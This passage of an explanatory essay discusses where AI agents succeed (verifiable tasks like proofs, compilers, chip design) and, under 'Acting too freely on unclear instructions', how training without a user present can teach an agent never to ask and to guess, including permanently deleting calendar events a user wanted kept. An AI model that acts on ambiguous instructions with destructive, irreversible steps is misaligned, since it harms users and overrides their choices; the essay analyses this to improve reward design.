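These results seem hard to reconcile with what agents have done elsewhere. A team of Claude agents reproduced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in just over a day, and an earlier team wrote a working compiler. Moonshot AI reports that K3 designed a small chip in a single 48-hour run without human help, and that in simulation the chip ran a tiny language model at more than 8,700 tokens per second. K3 also took about two hours to reproduce a set of astrophysics results that would take an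 experienced researcher one or two weeks. Companies choose such examples after the fact, so they show what agents can do but not how often they succeed.

In all of these cases, the agents could check their progress against an external test. A proof checker accepts or rejects each step, a compiler builds the test programs or doesn't, and design software measures whether a chip meets its timing. Training rewards the same kind of work, so one would expect agents to be strongest at it.

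Epoch's task also had checkable results, since the agents could train a model with their new method and measure how much it improved, so checkable results can't be the whole explanation. But each experiment cost real money and gave a noisy answer, whereas checking a line of a proof is cheap and certain. An agent that can afford only a few dozen experiments has to choose them well, because it can't make up for poor judgement with thousands of attempts. METR raises a related concern that, on benchmarks for AI research, agents may find good solutions to textbook problems and still be unable to improve the highly optimised algorithms that leading labs use.

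Familiarity with the task probably matters as well. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol successfully carried out the later training stages of Luna, a smaller OpenAI model, from a fairly underspecified prompt. But post-training has established methods, so Sol could fill the gaps in the prompt with standard practice. An agent asked for a method that nobody has published would have no such defaults.

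### Acting too freely on unclear instructions

Filling gaps in a prompt is useful only when the agent guesses what the user wants correctly. Moonshot attributes K3's excessive proactiveness to its training on long, difficult tasks. The company doesn't compare K3 with a version trained differently, but a simple calculation shows how the habit could develop.

Suppose a user tells the calendar agent to "clear out the old events". There is a 60% chance that the user wants them archived and a 40% chance that they want them deleted. In a training environment with nobody to answer questions, the agent gets an average reward of 0.6 for archiving the events and nothing for asking. After thousands of such tasks, it would learn never to ask. That habit would be wrong in a real office, where the user could answer in ten seconds.

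Adding a simulated user would give the agent a reason to ask questions, since an agent that asked before acting could then earn a reward close to 1. Barber and Denain's interviewees saw growing interest in environments where the agent deals with a user over several turns. A lab would also have to deduct a little reward for each question, or the agent might learn to check every trivial decision.

The reward should also reflect the consequences of a wrong guess. A pass-or-fail grader gives the same zero to an agent that permanently deletes events the user wanted to keep and to one that leaves the calendar untouched. Training with that grader gives the agent no incentive to prefer mistakes that someone can undo.
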